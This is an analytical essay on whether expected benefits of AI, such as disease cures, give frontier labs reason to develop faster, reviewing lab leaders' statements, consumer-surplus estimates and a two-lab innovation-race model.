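# Belief in AI's transformative benefits as a reason for AI labs to go faster

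## What is the argument for going faster, and what does it assume?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They have commercial reasons to move quickly, but some of their leaders have also promised material abundance and cures for most diseases, and anyone who believes these promises has another reason to hurry. If a future AI system would cure a disease, delaying the system means more people die of that disease. That is a reason to hurry even if the lab never earns anything from the cure.

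The plainest recent statement of the argument is *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Barnett favors acceleration largely because he expects it to bring billions of people alive today faster medical progress, much greater prosperity and a wider variety of products. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) reasons similarly about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of an illness. *Superintelligence 27*, an earlier reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, also lists as a reason for speed that people now alive may die before advanced technology can save them.

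Spelled out for a single lab, the argument has five premises:

1. AI will bring people gains far larger than what they pay for it.
2. Those gains come sooner if AI capabilities advance sooner.
3. Waiting costs lives.
4. One lab's speed changes the date at which the gains arrive.
5. The extra speed does not add risk worth more than the gain.

Each of these assumptions can be false while the other four are true. For instance, someone could be certain that AI will cure cancer and still doubt that any one company can make the cure arrive sooner.

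### What people gain beyond the price

Consumer surplus is what users gain from a product beyond the price they pay. If a patient would pay up to $10,000 for a drug priced at $500, her consumer surplus is $9,500. If the drug costs $100 to make and deliver, the maker earns $400 on the sale. If a delayed launch means she never gets the drug, the maker loses $400 and she loses $9,500. A firm that seeks only profit will spend up to $400 to prevent the delay, because it receives none of her $9,500.

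The course notes for Reed College's *Economics 201* describe one imaginary exception, a permanent monopolist who can charge each customer exactly what the product is worth to them. Such a seller would capture the whole social benefit, so profit alone would give it the right incentive. Real sellers capture far less. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business since the Second World War kept about 2.2 percent of the total surplus from their innovations, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research. For HIV drugs, Philipson and Jena (2005), in *Who Benefits from New Medical Technologies?*, put the innovators' share at 5 percent. Lindgren, Löfvendahl and colleagues (2021), in *Value appropriation in hepatitis C*, found that the share was 15 percent for the new hepatitis C drugs in Stockholm between 2014 and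 2019, and that it fell fast as competitors arrived and prices dropped.

CORE Econ's open textbook gives the usual conclusion that innovating firms may invest too little. But firms also have an incentive to invest too much, because they can make money by taking customers from a rival that sells nearly the same thing. Their profit then overstates how much they have benefited anyone.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated how much Americans value AI chatbots. In March 2026 they offered about 1,900 American users a random sum between $1 and $500 to give up all such tools for a month. From the share who accepted at each price, they calculated that the average user would want $124.50, or about $172 billion a year across 115 million adult users. By comparison, the main vendors' worldwide consumer revenue was around $14.2 billion in 2025. The team's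 newer estimate, on the page for Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026, although the value per user fell slightly after March.

Users do seem to keep most of the value, and the comparison if anything understates their share, since it sets one country's surplus against worldwide revenue. But the revenue figure leaves out business customers, nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and the surplus estimate excludes harms and benefits to third parties. The median user wanted only about $11 to give up the tools for a month, so a minority who value them very highly account for most of the total.

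There is a larger gap between these tools and the ones the argument describes. In the March survey, 83 percent of users used AI to look for information and 54 percent used it to write. Their surplus is real, but it is weak evidence about whether AI will lead to cures. An essay in Arena criticized people who discuss AI risk for usually naming the benefits only vaguely ("curing disease" and so on), and many enthusiasts are vague about them too.

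The first premise can also fail in medicine. Woods, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the shares of the value of branded pharmaceuticals accruing to manufacturers*, looked at 12 appraisals by NICE, the body that decides which treatments England's health service should fund. Earlier studies had estimated that patients receive 59 to 98 percent of the value of new drugs. Woods and colleagues also considered what else the health service could have bought with the money, measured in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life weighted by how good that year is. In their worked example, a drug gives a patient half a QALY but costs the service an extra £15,000, which would have bought a full QALY elsewhere, so the population loses half a QALY overall. For many of the real appraisals, they concluded that approving the drug would lower the population's health even in the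 long run, after the patent had expired and cheap copies had appeared. An AI product could also leave people worse off overall if a hospital or government paid for it by cutting something better.

### From better models to lives saved

Large gains may still arrive slowly. In the comments under Barnett's post, Guy Raveh suggested speeding up specialized scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down large language models. Barnett answered that medical AI alone would not be enough. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, he wrote, because the scanners depended on complementary industries such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He takes this as a reason to want general-purpose agents. But the example also weakens the case for going faster, because where progress depends on factories, trials and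 clinics, a model that arrives a year early may bring a cure forward by much less than a year. Bostrom similarly doubts that AI just short of human-level generality would reduce death rates quickly, since many treatments must go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach patients worldwide.

Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. That counts deaths from every cause, so it is roughly the most lives that a year of delay could lose, and the actual number depends on how many of those people the technology would have saved. Barnett writes that a ten-year delay would mean nearly a billion deaths that AI might have prevented. This looks too high, because at today's rate ten years of deaths from all causes come to about 620 million. AI could also bring enormous gains that save hardly anyone, if they are mostly cheaper goods and better software. Delay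 would then mean less money and comfort, which matter, but the argument is urgent because of the deaths.

The argument assumes that one lab can change when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work) arrives, and people probably skip this premise most often. Bostrom thinks AGI's timing may be hard to shift by much, because it depends on the technical difficulty of the problem and on investment that competition already drives. One company must have even less influence over it. If a lab works as hard as it can and releases a model in January 2027 instead of January 2028, but a competitor would have released an equally good one in February 2027 anyway, everyone else gets a model that good only a month sooner.

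Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points, but he would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. Both answers are consistent with counting expected deaths among people now alive. With eight billion people, ten points of extinction risk amount to 800 million expected deaths, compared with at most 62 million from a one-year delay. One point amounts to 80 million, compared with as many as 620 million from a ten-year delay. Whether a delay is worthwhile therefore depends on how much it would reduce the risk. Barnett thinks that it would do so very little and that the risk is very low to begin with. Many people who work on AI safety would dispute both claims.

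Delay also carries safety risks. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) points out that waiting gives researchers more time to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. But it also leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers, such as those from synthetic biology, that a superintelligent system might have reduced. He argues that delay tends to lower the total risk if the danger from AI is high relative to all the others combined, and to raise it if the danger from AI is relatively low.

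### Whose lives count, and when

The head count above includes only people alive now. That is nearly the right method on the person-affecting view, on which only the interests of people who exist, or will exist anyway, count. On the impersonal view, possible future people count too, so losing the whole future is a loss in addition to the deaths of the living.

The choice between these views can almost settle the question. In an earlier essay, *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that a future in space could hold far more than 10^23 human lives, and concluded that even a tiny reduction in extinction risk is worth more than saving billions of people through faster progress. Barnett replies in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years, and that AI systems that destroyed humanity might go on to build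 a civilization of their own. His reply doesn't depend on denying that future people matter. In his new paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view only to see what follows from it, and he warns in a note at the top of the forum version that a verdict on timing would also have to consider important factors he leaves out.

Pure time preference means valuing a benefit less only because it comes later, not because it is less certain or because one might be dead by then. A person with a pure time preference of 3 percent a year values a healthy year of life 24 years from now about half as much as a healthy year today. The chance to live for centuries would therefore justify less risk for that person than for someone who values all years equally.

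### Three things "accelerate" can mean

The commenter titotal asked Barnett how fast he thinks AI progress should be, and what should change to reach that speed. The question is fair because "faster" can refer to several quite different policies.

More chips, more researchers or lighter regulation would speed up the whole field, so every lab would reach a given level of capability earlier. In this case, the argument for going faster does not depend on whether one lab can shift the date alone, but the added risk comes from the whole industry at once.

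One lab can also compete harder by hiring more people or releasing its models with less testing. Some of what it wins will come from its rivals, and users may hardly notice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and they suspect the average user could swap one tool for another.

Going faster can also mean putting existing models to use sooner, in clinics, schools and offices, which doesn't require making models more capable. Much of Barnett's case on safety is about use. He argues that airplanes, elevators and anesthesia became safer because society gained experience with them at scale. That is a good reason to deploy today's models widely, but it supports building much stronger ones only if the lessons carry over, and titotal objected that people find it harder to adapt when change comes very fast.

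A person can consistently favor speed in developing AI but not in deploying it, or the reverse. For many of the cases he considers, Bostrom recommends reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). Others would prefer to use today's models everywhere and build the next ones slowly.

### Other reasons to hurry

A lab can race without caring about patients. The obvious motive is profit. Another is fear that a rival country will develop advanced AI first, which people often raise alongside AI's benefits in public debate. For example, *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026) was testimony to a US Senate committee in June 2026, at a hearing whose title included "Innovation, Affordability, and American Dominance". A third motive is the belief that somebody will build superintelligence regardless, and that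 it would be safest if one's own lab did it first.

All of these motives can make a lab go fast, so speed by itself is not evidence that anyone there wants to help the sick. The motives should, however, lead to different reactions when a competitor succeeds. If another lab cures Alzheimer's disease first, a company should be delighted if it wants the cure for its own sake, but not if it wants the revenue.

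A general slowdown would also affect these motives differently. If every lab in every country agreed to slow down by the same amount, and the agreement held, the fear of a rival country would lose most of its force, and so would the wish to beat less careful labs. A profit-seeking company might even be relieved, since it could spend less on the race. But a lab moved by the benefits would still object, because the patients would be waiting just as long.

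## What have lab leaders said AI will bring, and do they conclude that speed matters?

Marc Andreessen, an investor whose venture capital firm backs AI companies, has made the bluntest case that AI should go faster because people are dying. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that AI could fix scores of common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. He argued that slowing AI down would therefore lead to deaths, and he described deaths that AI would have prevented if it had not been blocked as "a form of murder".

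Andreessen doesn't estimate how many lives are at stake or ask how much danger faster AI might add. He lists "existential risk" among the ideas that he thinks have demoralized society, so he sees little to weigh against the benefits. Some leaders of frontier labs promise at least as much. But Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all signed a public statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so they can't conclude as easily that the benefits justify going faster. In the essays and interviews below, neither they nor Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argues that labs should build AI faster because patients are waiting. Amodei comes closest to giving that reason, but he wants AI development to slow down.

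### Amodei: a century of biology in a decade

The most detailed of these visions is Amodei's (2024) essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. It is about what he calls powerful AI, or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In a March 2025 interview, CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he described such models as having the intelligence of Nobel Prize winners across many fields and being able to do any job a person can do remotely. He predicts that once this AI exists, it will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* lists some of the results he expects, including the prevention and treatment of nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and the elimination of most cancers.

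Amodei bases the estimate on a claim about how biology advances. He suggests that perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which looks more like skill than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come years sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Since most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, many AI systems could pursue them at once. He guesses that powerful AI would make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

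The CRISPR example is less clear than he makes it sound. For much of those 25 years nobody knew what the sequences did in bacteria, and finding out took experiments. Smarter researchers might have shortened the wait, but probably by much less than 25 years.

Amodei names limits of this kind. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and studies in people can take years or decades. Biological data is often poor, and living systems are so complicated that it's hard to change one part predictably. He is "very skeptical" that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to it delivering 1,000 years in 5 to 10. These views are consistent if the main obstacle is a fixed delay, because experiments need a certain number of rounds however clever the experimenter is, while many lines of research can run side by side.

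A fixed delay would also support the argument for going faster. If cures always arrive about seven years after powerful AI, getting powerful AI a year earlier brings the cures a year earlier. So if Amodei is right about biology, the second of the five premises (that gains come sooner if capabilities advance sooner) is fairly strong.

His dates have been steady. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or much later, and he wrote that on an aggressive timeline the medical gains might all arrive 7 to 12 years from then, between 2031 and 2036. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", which is the same window. But in the first essay the years were counted only once powerful AI existed, and the newer statement has no such condition. In the 2025 interview he was 70 or 80 percent confident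 that models would reach Nobel level within two to four years, but he has given no probability for the cures.

In 2024, Amodei explained that he and Anthropic had said little about AI's benefits because most of them seemed inevitable unless the risks derailed everything. He thought market forces would bring the benefits anyway, while the size of the risks depended on what people did. This comes close to rejecting the fourth premise, that one lab's speed changes when the benefits arrive. He also described the risks as the only thing standing between humanity and a very good future. If so, larger benefits mean there is more to lose by being careless, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the patients AI might have helped.

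By September 2026 Amodei was writing about the harm of delay in more personal terms. His father died of a disease that medicine learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. "I feel the urgency personally," he wrote. He says in the same essay that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. But he also says that building it too fast is reckless, and the essay is a call to slow down.

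He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong, if labs used the time for alignment research. He doesn't compare this with the lives a delay might lose, which at the current death rate would be at most about 124 million over two years. Among eight billion people, a 1.5-percentage-point increase in extinction risk would cause about as many expected deaths. A two-year delay that reduced the risk by more than that would save lives on balance, even without counting future generations, but one that reduced it by only a tenth of a point might not.

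In November, Amodei returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing as a former biologist who had gone into AI hoping to speed up medicine. He objects to the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks careful developers and governments can make the chance very small. He accepts a slower pace but considers stopping or pausing undesirable, partly because of AI's benefits and partly because he fears authoritarian states would build AI first and believes people can build it safely.

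He admits that this view is in some tension with his company's strategy. He wants Anthropic to show other labs that responsible practices are good for business. This works best if Anthropic is the leading company, which gives it a reason to move quickly that is unrelated to patients. But being in the lead also accelerates the field.

### Altman: abundance, and "some bad things"

Altman's promises are broader and less medical. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with these and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. He expected systems that produce novel insights to arrive in 2026, and thought robots that do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. He speculated that by 2035 people might go from solving high-energy physics one year to starting to colonize space the next.

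Altman says much less about disease. He notes that people still die of it and have already begun to wonder when AI will develop cures, but he doesn't promise to end any illness by any date. Without such a promise, it is hard to say how many people would die because of a year's delay. Most of the benefits he describes in the essay are wealth, new inventions and faster discovery, so on his account delay mainly keeps people poorer for longer.

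His plan is also for the world to solve the alignment problem first, and then make superintelligence cheap and available to everyone. If alignment took ten years, at least the second step would have to wait ten years, though he doesn't discuss that possibility. He writes that the takeoff "has started", but he is describing what is happening, not asking for more speed.

OpenAI's older *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) draws a conclusion from the benefits more openly. It says that because the upside of AGI is so great, stopping its development forever is neither possible nor desirable. The company also preferred a gradual transition to a sudden one and said it would act as if the risks were existential. Almost anyone who expects large benefits could agree that development shouldn't stop forever, but it doesn't follow that AGI should arrive in 2028 rather than 2032.

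Altman came closer to an explicit trade-off in October 2026, when Politico asked him how OpenAI differed from Anthropic. He answered that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology", according to Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026). Patrick Gaspard of the Center for American Progress, whose reaction gave the article its title, accused the industry of asking the public to accept harm for its profits. The pollster Adam Carlson complained that Altman hadn't specified which bad things he meant.

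Carlson's complaint seems unfair to the interview as a whole. According to *סם אלטמן*, in the Israeli newspaper Globes, Altman distinguished fraud, misuse and computer break-ins from truly catastrophic scenarios such as losing control of AI. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on AI's future* instead gives the impression that he doesn't believe in the catastrophic risks at all. The Globes account fits better with what he said before and after. Three weeks earlier, he had called losing control of the future to AI "unacceptable", as Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports.

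He was also talking mostly about who should be allowed to use AI. He opposed having a single lab in San Francisco keep the technology and hand out its benefits, and he predicted that under light regulation people would do "orders of magnitude more" good than bad with it. This is an argument for giving people access to AI and tolerating ordinary crime as a result, and it has little bearing on how fast OpenAI should make its next model more capable.

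Altman has become more cautious about speed. In the September statement, he wrote that pacing means accepting slower progress than might otherwise be possible, but that it would be "well worth this cost". In November, Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* quoted him as saying that it would be "very bad" if the world and the AI companies treated the next four years like the last four.

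On November 30, OpenAI published an essay credited to Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. In a passage quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), the company says it believes it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and cites scientific discovery, new treatments and national security. But it also wants limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), the essay concludes that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

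That is a strong statement from anyone who thinks superintelligence would cure most diseases, because never building it would mean losing those cures permanently. Andreessen objects even to delaying them. Altman can still value the cures highly, but he must think losing control would be worse than going without them.

### Hassabis: "solve everything else"

Of the four, Hassabis has the closest connection to medicine. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports that he became Alphabet's chief scientist and chair of Google DeepMind in August 2026, no longer manages the lab day to day, and still runs Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in 2026. Its next step is to get its drug candidates into clinical evaluation,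 so it has yet to show that any of them works in patients.

Hassabis made his most sweeping statements in 2025. In April he told the CBS program *60 Minutes* that AI might help cure all disease, maybe within the next decade or so. In June he told Wired that if everything went well, AGI would bring "radical abundance", with cures for terrible diseases, longer lives and new sources of energy. *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (Wilkins, 2025) takes its headline from the same interview, in which he said he expected the colonization to begin in 2030.

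By October 2026 he sounded more measured about medicine. In a profile summarized by Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he said curing cancer involved "hard things, but not impossible things", and he saw no insurmountable obstacle. Meanwhile, he came to expect AGI much sooner. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he forecast it in 5 to 10 years in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and in two or three years in October.

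Hassabis summed up his original plan for the lab as "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else." On its face, this plan is a reason to finish step one as soon as possible. But when the interviewer for Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* asked what it would take to win, Hassabis answered that winning means helping humanity bring AGI into the world safely and for everyone's benefit, and he did not mention getting there first.

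When Demis Hassabis speaks of urgency, he means urgency about preparing for AGI. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* is about what he wants done in the "precious window" before AGI comes. According to the Free Press Journal, his remark that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation" is an objection to writing rules before people understand the technology better, and he had recently warned of a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised their safety standards.

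### Zuckerberg: a superintelligence for each person

Zuckerberg's vision is the least medical of all. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a short Meta letter published in July 2025, he wrote that developing superintelligence was "now in sight". He expected AI to produce abundance, but thought it would matter even more for everyone to have a personal superintelligence that helped them reach their goals, create things, have adventures and be better friends. He mentioned health only in two sentences about human progress so far, and promised no cures.

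He gives no date for any particular benefit. He writes that the rest of the decade will probably determine whether superintelligence becomes a tool of personal empowerment or a force that replaces large parts of society. This makes the next few years important for the direction AI takes, but a slower pace might leave more time to choose that direction. He adds that superintelligence will raise new safety concerns and that Meta will have to be careful about which models it releases openly.

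Nothing in the letter suggests that people would die because of a delay. Someone who shared Zuckerberg's hopes would want a personal superintelligence soon the way people want any good product soon.

His letter also shows how easily a vision can match a company's products. Meta runs social networks and sells smart glasses, and Zuckerberg predicts that people will spend less time in productivity software and more time "creating and connecting", and that glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears will be among people's main computing devices.

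### Are these visions marketing?

Some commentators see lab leaders' promises about AI as sales pitches. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI 'superintelligence'*, called Zuckerberg's message an underwhelming "pitch". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) said many of Altman's statements seemed more like "hustles" or "pitches" than attempts to think about the future. Kurt Cobb, in Resilience's *Altman to humanity* (2026), objected that the industry relies on what AI will supposedly do because what it can do now is much less impressive.

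Even the pro-growth newsletter writer fasterplease, a sympathetic reader, noted in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* that Altman is "hardly a disinterested observer" and read his essay as a serious piece that also tries to persuade. This seems about right, and it probably applies to all four men. A CEO can sincerely expect AI to cure cancer and also know that saying so will help him raise money and hire researchers.

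In 2024, Amodei explained why he had kept quiet about AI's benefits. One reason was that AI companies that dwell on them can sound like propagandists, or as if they want to distract people from the downsides. He added that it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time promoting what you sell. He wrote about the benefits at length anyway, because he thought fear alone wouldn't motivate people and they also needed hope.

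Stephen Cave, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, makes a related case for such writing in *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026), an essay he wrote for an institute that belongs to Google DeepMind. He argues that if AGI is going to transform society, people have to decide which transformations they want, and that avoiding catastrophe is too modest a goal. Given where the essay was published, a lab has an interest in this argument too, although that doesn't make it wrong.

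The usual reply to the charge that lab leaders are advertising is that they also publish warnings, which advertisers would be unlikely to do. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman says that whole classes of jobs will disappear and that a small misalignment could do great harm across hundreds of millions of users, though Ars Technica's writer took the essay's central thesis to be that AI is "all upside". thezvi makes a fairer criticism in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when by default it won't be. thezvi accepts that Altman mentions the dangers but disputes how much weight he gives them.

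Cobb puts Altman's October remark about accepting bad things next to Altman's earlier statements that AI might destroy civilization, and argues that no benefit could justify any risk of that, however small. This reading of the interview is unfair, because Altman had excluded catastrophes from what he asked people to accept. But Cobb's underlying point doesn't depend on the interview. Altman has said that the chance of civilizational collapse is above zero, yet his company keeps building AI, and the expected benefits are a large part of its justification.

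The warnings don't fully rebut the charge of marketing either. Arena mentions that some people also dismiss talk of catastrophic risk as "hype" or "marketing". They have a point, because anyone who says a product might soon be able to take over the internet is also saying it is extremely powerful, and investors may pay attention only to the second claim.

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of what it values than its written statements. When the host of the 2025 interview told Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission "all marketing", Amodei said that the company had held back the first version of its model Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure about safety and didn't want to start a race. He said it had also paid for years of research, with no commercial value at the time, into the inner workings of models. Although Amodei is describing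 his own company, he does point to sacrifices. They are evidence that Anthropic cares about safety, but a company could make both without valuing the cures at all.

If the visions were only sales talk, it would also be a little surprising that the labs so rarely use Andreessen's argument that people will die if AI is regulated. That argument would be very convenient for a company, and it is only one step beyond the cures that Amodei and Hassabis have already talked about. The labs may avoid it because they don't believe it, or because it would sound terrible next to their own warnings about extinction.

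The table separates the promises from the conclusions about speed.

| Who | Main benefits | When | Conditions | Does he conclude that faster is better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Cures for most major diseases, faster growth | 2031–2036 | Powerful AI exists; developers manage the risks | No. Stopping would be wrong, but AI should slow down |
| Altman (OpenAI) | Abundant intelligence and energy, faster science | 2030s | Alignment first, good governance, wide access | No. Keep building, within limits |
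| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | An end to disease, "radical abundance" | From about 2030; disease by about 2035 | Everything goes well; safe stewardship | No. The urgency is about preparing |
| Zuckerberg (Meta) | Personal empowerment, abundance | No date for benefits | Care over safety and open release | No. He only promises benefits |
| Andreessen (investor) | AI that prevents many common causes of death | No date | That nobody blocks it | Yes. Any slowing costs lives |

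## How would valuing the benefits change the way a lab races?

A lab can value its users' gains for their own sake. Economists usually model such a firm as maximizing its profit plus θ times consumer surplus, where θ, the benefit weight, is how much the firm values a dollar of other people's gain relative to a dollar of its own profit. Suppose two such firms sell the same product at a price P = a − Q, where Q is the total quantity they sell, and each unit costs c to make. Each firm then produces (a − c)/(3 − 2θ), so firms that care more sell more. With θ = 0.2, each sells about 15 percent more than it would if both wanted only profit, and the price is lower. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm derived the version for any number of firms in *Strategic Corporate Social Responsibility* (2017). Königstein and Müller had already argued in *Why firms should care for customers* (2001) that a firm can benefit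 from caring about its customers' welfare. Kopel and Brand (2012) studied a caring firm competing with a profit-only one and found that if their costs are similar, the caring firm gets the larger market share and the higher profit.

Such firms also do more research. Buccella, Fanti and Gori (2021), in *R&D innovation with socially responsible firms*, modeled two firms that can spend money on research to make production cheaper and can't copy each other's findings. The more weight the firms put on consumer surplus, the more they spend. But research in this model only lowers costs. The argument for going faster is about when a benefit arrives, so we need a model of a race to examine it.

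### Two labs and one prize

In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1980), Lee and Wilde modeled firms competing for a reward that only the first to innovate receives. They adapted a model by Glenn Loury in which firms commit all their research money at the start. In Lee and Wilde's version, firms spend the money over time and stop once one of them succeeds.

Their firms care only about profit, but it is easy to add a weight for how much they value AI's benefits. Suppose two labs are trying to build the same AI system.

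- Lab i chooses hᵢ, its yearly rate of success. A rate of 0.146 means roughly a 14 percent chance of succeeding within a year.
- Running at that rate costs khᵢ²/2 a year, so going twice as fast costs four times as much.
- The winner earns π and the loser earns nothing.
- Users gain S, whichever lab wins.
- Both labs discount later gains at a yearly rate r.

Until somebody succeeds, lab i expects hᵢπ a year from the chance of winning. It also values the chance that users will be served by one lab or the other, at (hᵢ + hⱼ)θS a year. Subtracting its running cost, and allowing for discounting and for the chance that the race ends, the whole race is worth this much to lab i:

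[hᵢπ + (hᵢ + hⱼ)θS − khᵢ²/2] / (r + hᵢ + hⱼ)

The lab picks the hᵢ that makes this as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero and simplifying gives:

π(r + hⱼ) + rθS = k[hᵢ(r + hᵢ + hⱼ) − hᵢ²/2]

The left side is the gain from a little more speed, and the right side is the cost. Term by term:

- πr is what the lab loses when its own prize comes a year later.
- πhⱼ is the risk that the rival takes the prize in the meantime.
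- rθS is the value to the lab of the surplus that users lose in one year of delay.
- The right side is the extra running cost, minus a saving, because a lab that succeeds sooner also stops paying sooner.

The rival's speed hⱼ multiplies the prize but not the users' gain S, because the lab loses its prize if the rival wins, while users still get S.

### What the weight does to the wait

As an illustration, let r = 0.05, π = 1 and k = 5. Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2.2 percent of the total surplus gives a starting point for S. If the winner's π of 1 is 2.2 percent of the total, the total is about 45 and users get about 44. The values of r, π and k are only convenient choices, so the waits below are not forecasts.

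| Who values users' gains | Lab A's rate | Lab B's rate | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lab | 0.146 | 0.146 | 3.4 years |
| Both, θ = 0.05 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 2.4 years |
| Both, θ = 0.2 | 0.310 | 0.310 | 1.6 years |
| Only Lab A, θ = 0.2 | 0.340 | 0.165 | 2.0 years |

Even a small weight on users' surplus has a large effect because S is much larger than π. A lab with θ = 0.05 values a dollar of users' surplus at only five cents, yet the expected wait falls by a year. At θ = 0.2, a year's delay reduces the lab's payoff by 0.44 through users' lost surplus but by only 0.05 through discounting of its own prize.

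One lab's concern for users can speed up the whole industry. When only Lab A cares about users, its profit-only rival also speeds up, from 0.146 to 0.165, because it is now more likely to lose the prize.

These results depend heavily on Nordhaus's figure, which may not fit AI. With Philipson and Jena's 5 percent for HIV drugs, S would be about 19 and the wait at θ = 0.2 would be 2.1 years. With Lindgren and colleagues' 15 percent for hepatitis C drugs, S would be under 6 and the wait would be 2.8 years. The more of the value a lab can capture as profit, the less difference it makes whether the lab also cares about users.

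The 5 percent rate also assumes that a year's delay only makes the product worth a little less to each user. If the product is a cure, people who die during that year lose all of its benefit. Under 1 percent of the population dies each year at today's death rate, so counting them would raise the yearly loss from 5 percent of S to about 6 percent. This estimate assumes that S is spread evenly over everyone, and it would be far too low if most of the benefit went to people who are already dying.

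The model so far leaves out harm, so faster is mostly better. A planner who counted everyone's dollars equally, including the labs' costs, would want an expected wait of only about 0.8 years. Even the labs with θ = 0.2 are slower than that. If AI could do no harm, a lab that hurried for its users' sake would partly correct a market failure.

### What a published vision reveals

Essays like *Machines of Loving Grace* are about how large AI's benefits to society could be. Its prediction of cures for most diseases evidently reflects a belief that the benefits are enormous, but a lab that wanted only profit could believe the same thing and publish the same essay. The essay doesn't state how much profit the lab would give up to get those cures sooner.

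The labs' speed depends on θ and S only through their product, θS. Two labs with θ = 0.2 and S = 44 race exactly as fast as two labs with θ = 0.02 that expect users to gain ten times as much. So a lab doesn't have to be very altruistic for the benefits to influence it. Someone who would give up only two cents to bring a stranger a dollar (θ = 0.02) may still race hard if he believes people will soon gain a great deal.

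An observer can't infer θ from the labs' speed either, because two labs that want only profit would also have an expected wait of 1.6 years if the prize were 2.2 instead of 1.

Real concern for users could even be a business decision. In Planer-Friedrich and Sahm's model, profit-seeking owners choose θ before the firms compete, for instance by hiring a manager whose social concerns everyone knows about. When a firm commits to selling more, its rival sells less, so the owners gain from a manager who really does care. With two firms, the chosen θ is about 0.22 under their formula. But because both firms' owners make this choice, each firm earns about 23 percent less profit than if neither had cared.

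This strategy fails in the race above because the rival speeds up in response. When Lab A alone has θ = 0.2, its expected profit falls from 0.27 to 0.09. Owners who wanted only profit would therefore have no reason to hire a chief executive who hurries for the users' sake, unless a reputation for doing so attracted staff or investors, which the model leaves out.

### When somebody else would get there anyway

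The benefits give a lab less reason to speed up as its rivals get faster. This is easiest to see by fixing the rival's rate and working out the rate a lab would choose in reply, using the same numbers as before.

| Rival's rate | Reply of a profit-only lab | Reply of a lab with θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no rival) | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.146 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Caring about users quadruples the lab's speed when it has no rival, but makes almost no difference when a rival has a rate of 5 and will therefore probably succeed within months. In that case, users will soon get their gains whatever the lab does, so hurrying does little for them.

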